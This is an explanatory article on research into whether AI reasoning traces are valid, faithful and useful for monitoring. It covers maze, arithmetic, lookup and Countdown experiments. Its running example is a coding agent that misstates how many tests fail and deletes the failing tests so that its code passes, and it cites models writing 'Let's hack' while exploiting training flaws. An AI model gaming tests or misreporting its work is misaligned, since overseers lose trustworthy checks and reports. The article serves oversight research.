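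A monitor doesn't need a valid derivation. Suppose a programming agent writes that seven tests fail, when only six do, and that it will delete the failing tests so that its code passes. The count is false, so a strict checker would reject the trace, but the trace still reveals the cheating. A trace with no errors could leave the deletion out. If Z is the property that the monitor looks for, such as cheating, the trace is informative when

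P(Z | answer, trace) ≠ P(Z | answer).

The maze traces pass this test if Z is the correctness of the plan and the monitor is given only the trace and the plan's text, without a separate plan checker. Plans were correct far more often when the trace was error-free than when the monitor rejected it. However, that monitor checks traces exactly, and a monitor of prose has no comparable method.

The paper by Korbak and colleagues contains no new measurements, but it cites cases in which models that exploited flaws in their training or manipulated data wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces. Guan and colleagues later proposed a score to measure monitorability directly in *Monitoring monitorability*, presented in 2026. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) extends the score to cases where the model needs its trace to reach the answer, and finds that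 even then the trace can fail to reveal the main influences on the answer.

A monitor can also miss what the trace does reveal. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore argues that a test of faithfulness cannot replace a test of monitorability, or vice versa.

### From small models to large ones

Kambhampati and colleagues' argument is strongest if the quality of the training data is the main difference between small and large models. But large models are also more capable, and some errors in the small models' traces may come from the models' size. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the much larger Qwen3-8B on mazes, it never wrote an invalid trace before a correct plan on familiar kinds of maze, but it often did on one unfamiliar kind. Scale may therefore make invalid traces rarer without eliminating them.

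Large models are pretrained on human text, unlike the small maze models. Korbak and colleagues take this pretraining as a reason to expect readable traces. For Kambhampati and colleagues, it explains why a trace would sound like reasoning even if the model used it for something else. Reading more traces won't settle the matter, because the same text fits both accounts.

The best evidence that a trace's content matters comes from tasks that require written steps. On long arithmetic problems, correct traces raised accuracy far above the level without a trace, while traces from other problems did not. But the model could still use the text differently from how people read it. Korbak and colleagues concede this and leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

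There is little evidence from the largest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that audits still consistently find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some well-known failures of reasoning models came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that negative results on small open models may not hold for the newest ones. This weakens the case for extending the maze results to the newest models, but it is not evidence that those models' traces are valid or faithful.

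The two sides draw several conclusions, which need different premises:

| Conclusion | Premise it needs | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| A convincing trace does not guarantee a sound solution | large models also give right answers after wrong steps | good, from maths and physics solutions as well as small models |
| Nobody should rely on traces for monitoring | traces reveal little about what the model is doing | weak, because tests of validity do not measure this |
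| Monitoring can reliably catch serious misbehaviour | such behaviour needs written steps, in words that keep their usual meaning | theory for long chains of steps, mostly examples for the rest |

The advice to check answers is useful only if someone can check them. It works for plans and formal proofs, but less well for a medical recommendation. In the programming example, the check might consist of the tests that the agent deleted.

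### Replacing single steps

Neither the maze study nor the arithmetic study measured faithfulness. A more direct test changes one written step and looks at what happens to the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on chains of two to six lookups among invented names. A simple case might contain these facts:

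- The friend of Dax is Wug.
- The boss of Wug is Toma.
- The boss of Zib is Rell.

A model is asked who the boss of Dax's friend is. It writes "Wug" as its first step, then "Toma", and answers Toma. If someone changes the first step to "Zib", a model that relies on what it wrote should answer Rell, Zib's boss. The researchers can predict this answer because the task has exact rules. In ordinary prose, a changed answer would show only that the edit had some effect.

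In one version of the test, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. In the other version, they left the written name unchanged and replaced the model's activations there with those from a run with a different step. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. Changing the activations for the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the original fact.

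They conclude that editing text overstates faithfulness, but the lower figure they got by replacing activations may be an underestimate. They replaced the activations only after layer 8 of 36, so the model could still read the original name from the earlier layers. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the step.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Replacing its activations produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. The larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Two models are too few to establish a trend. The experiment also used only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which excluded more than half of the smaller model's runs.

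Li and colleagues found much smaller effects in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary reasoning tests. They first estimated when a model had settled on its answer, by converting its internal activations at each step into a probability for the right answer. Then they replaced one step with text of the same length from another solution:

| Step replaced | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
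|---|---|
| A step after the model had settled on its answer | −0.2, indistinguishable from zero |
| A nearby step | −2.0 |
| A random other step | −2.1 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models ignore much of what they write after settling on an answer. But the effect was small everywhere, probably because the researchers left the later steps in place. If the last line of a solution still contains the answer, the model can copy it even if an earlier step was changed. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane deleted the later steps, so their model had to continue from the changed step.

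Tests on commercial models also give mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing any single step changed fewer than 2% of Claude Opus 4.6-R's answers to 486 medical questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, individual steps were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. The first result may mean that the steps played no part in producing the answers, but a model that knows a medical fact may not need any particular step, and a good explanation often repeats its main point. A low score on this test is therefore weaker evidence against faithfulness than a high score is for it.

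### Reading correctness from a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside the model for information missing from the trace. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters from scratch on ChainSearch, a version of Countdown in which the model combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier set of numbers.

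A formal domain makes this study possible because, for each set of numbers, either some sequence of operations still leads to the target or none does. If the target is 425 and only 3 and 450 remain, the search has failed, since the available results are 453, 447, 1,350 and 150. A program can label every position in every trace this way by trying all the combinations. Ordinary prose has no such label for whether the reasoning can still reach the right answer. The small model also made it practical to test many positions and components.

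Exact rules also make mistakes easy to find, including one in the paper. It starts from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, and states that 425 is now out of reach. But

450 − (3 × (50 ÷ 10) + 10) = 425.

This may be only a slip in the example. If the program that labelled the data made the same mistake, some of the labels are wrong too.

Nwadike and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer. They measured how often a probe scored a successful trace higher than a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes beat guessing early in the trace and reached about 0.94 by the end. This may be partly because some problems are harder from the start, and because the calculations written near the end already show whether the search has succeeded. Comparing the probes with a classifier that saw only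 the text would show how much the activations add.

The researchers then tested whether the model could use this information. They shifted its activations in the direction associated with correct answers and had it solve the problems again. In one of the best results, this corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Another setting corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. No method consistently improved the results, not even one optimised to make correct answers more likely.

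A probe can therefore detect that a search is going well without finding anything that drives the search. Likewise, when a model reasons in prose, monitoring its activations could help predict errors but would not establish how the model reached its answer.

### A middle position

Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, ran arithmetic experiments and drew a narrower conclusion than the position paper does. They write that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, and that they measured neither faithfulness nor the accuracy of a monitor. They accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect. Because their models are small and their problems artificial, they consider it unwarranted to extrapolate directly from their results to the leading models.

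Since the validity of traces fell on arithmetic problems longer than those in training, we can't assume that traces which are reliable on familiar tasks will stay reliable on unfamiliar, harder ones. This argument assumes only that such a decline is possible in large models, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it happens at the same rate.

They also call validity a prerequisite for interpreting what a trace means. That is right if the trace is used as a proof, but too strict if it is used for monitoring. The programming agent's plan to delete the tests is useful to a monitor even though the agent's count is wrong.

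Puduppully and colleagues recommend treating traces as observations of a model's behaviour and testing explanations by changing the problem or the training data. Replacing single steps in a trace is a similar kind of test. Outsiders can run few such tests on the original traces of the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish them. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a mathematical proof in 2026, it published a rewritten summary, from which readers cannot tell whether the original steps were valid or whether the model used them.
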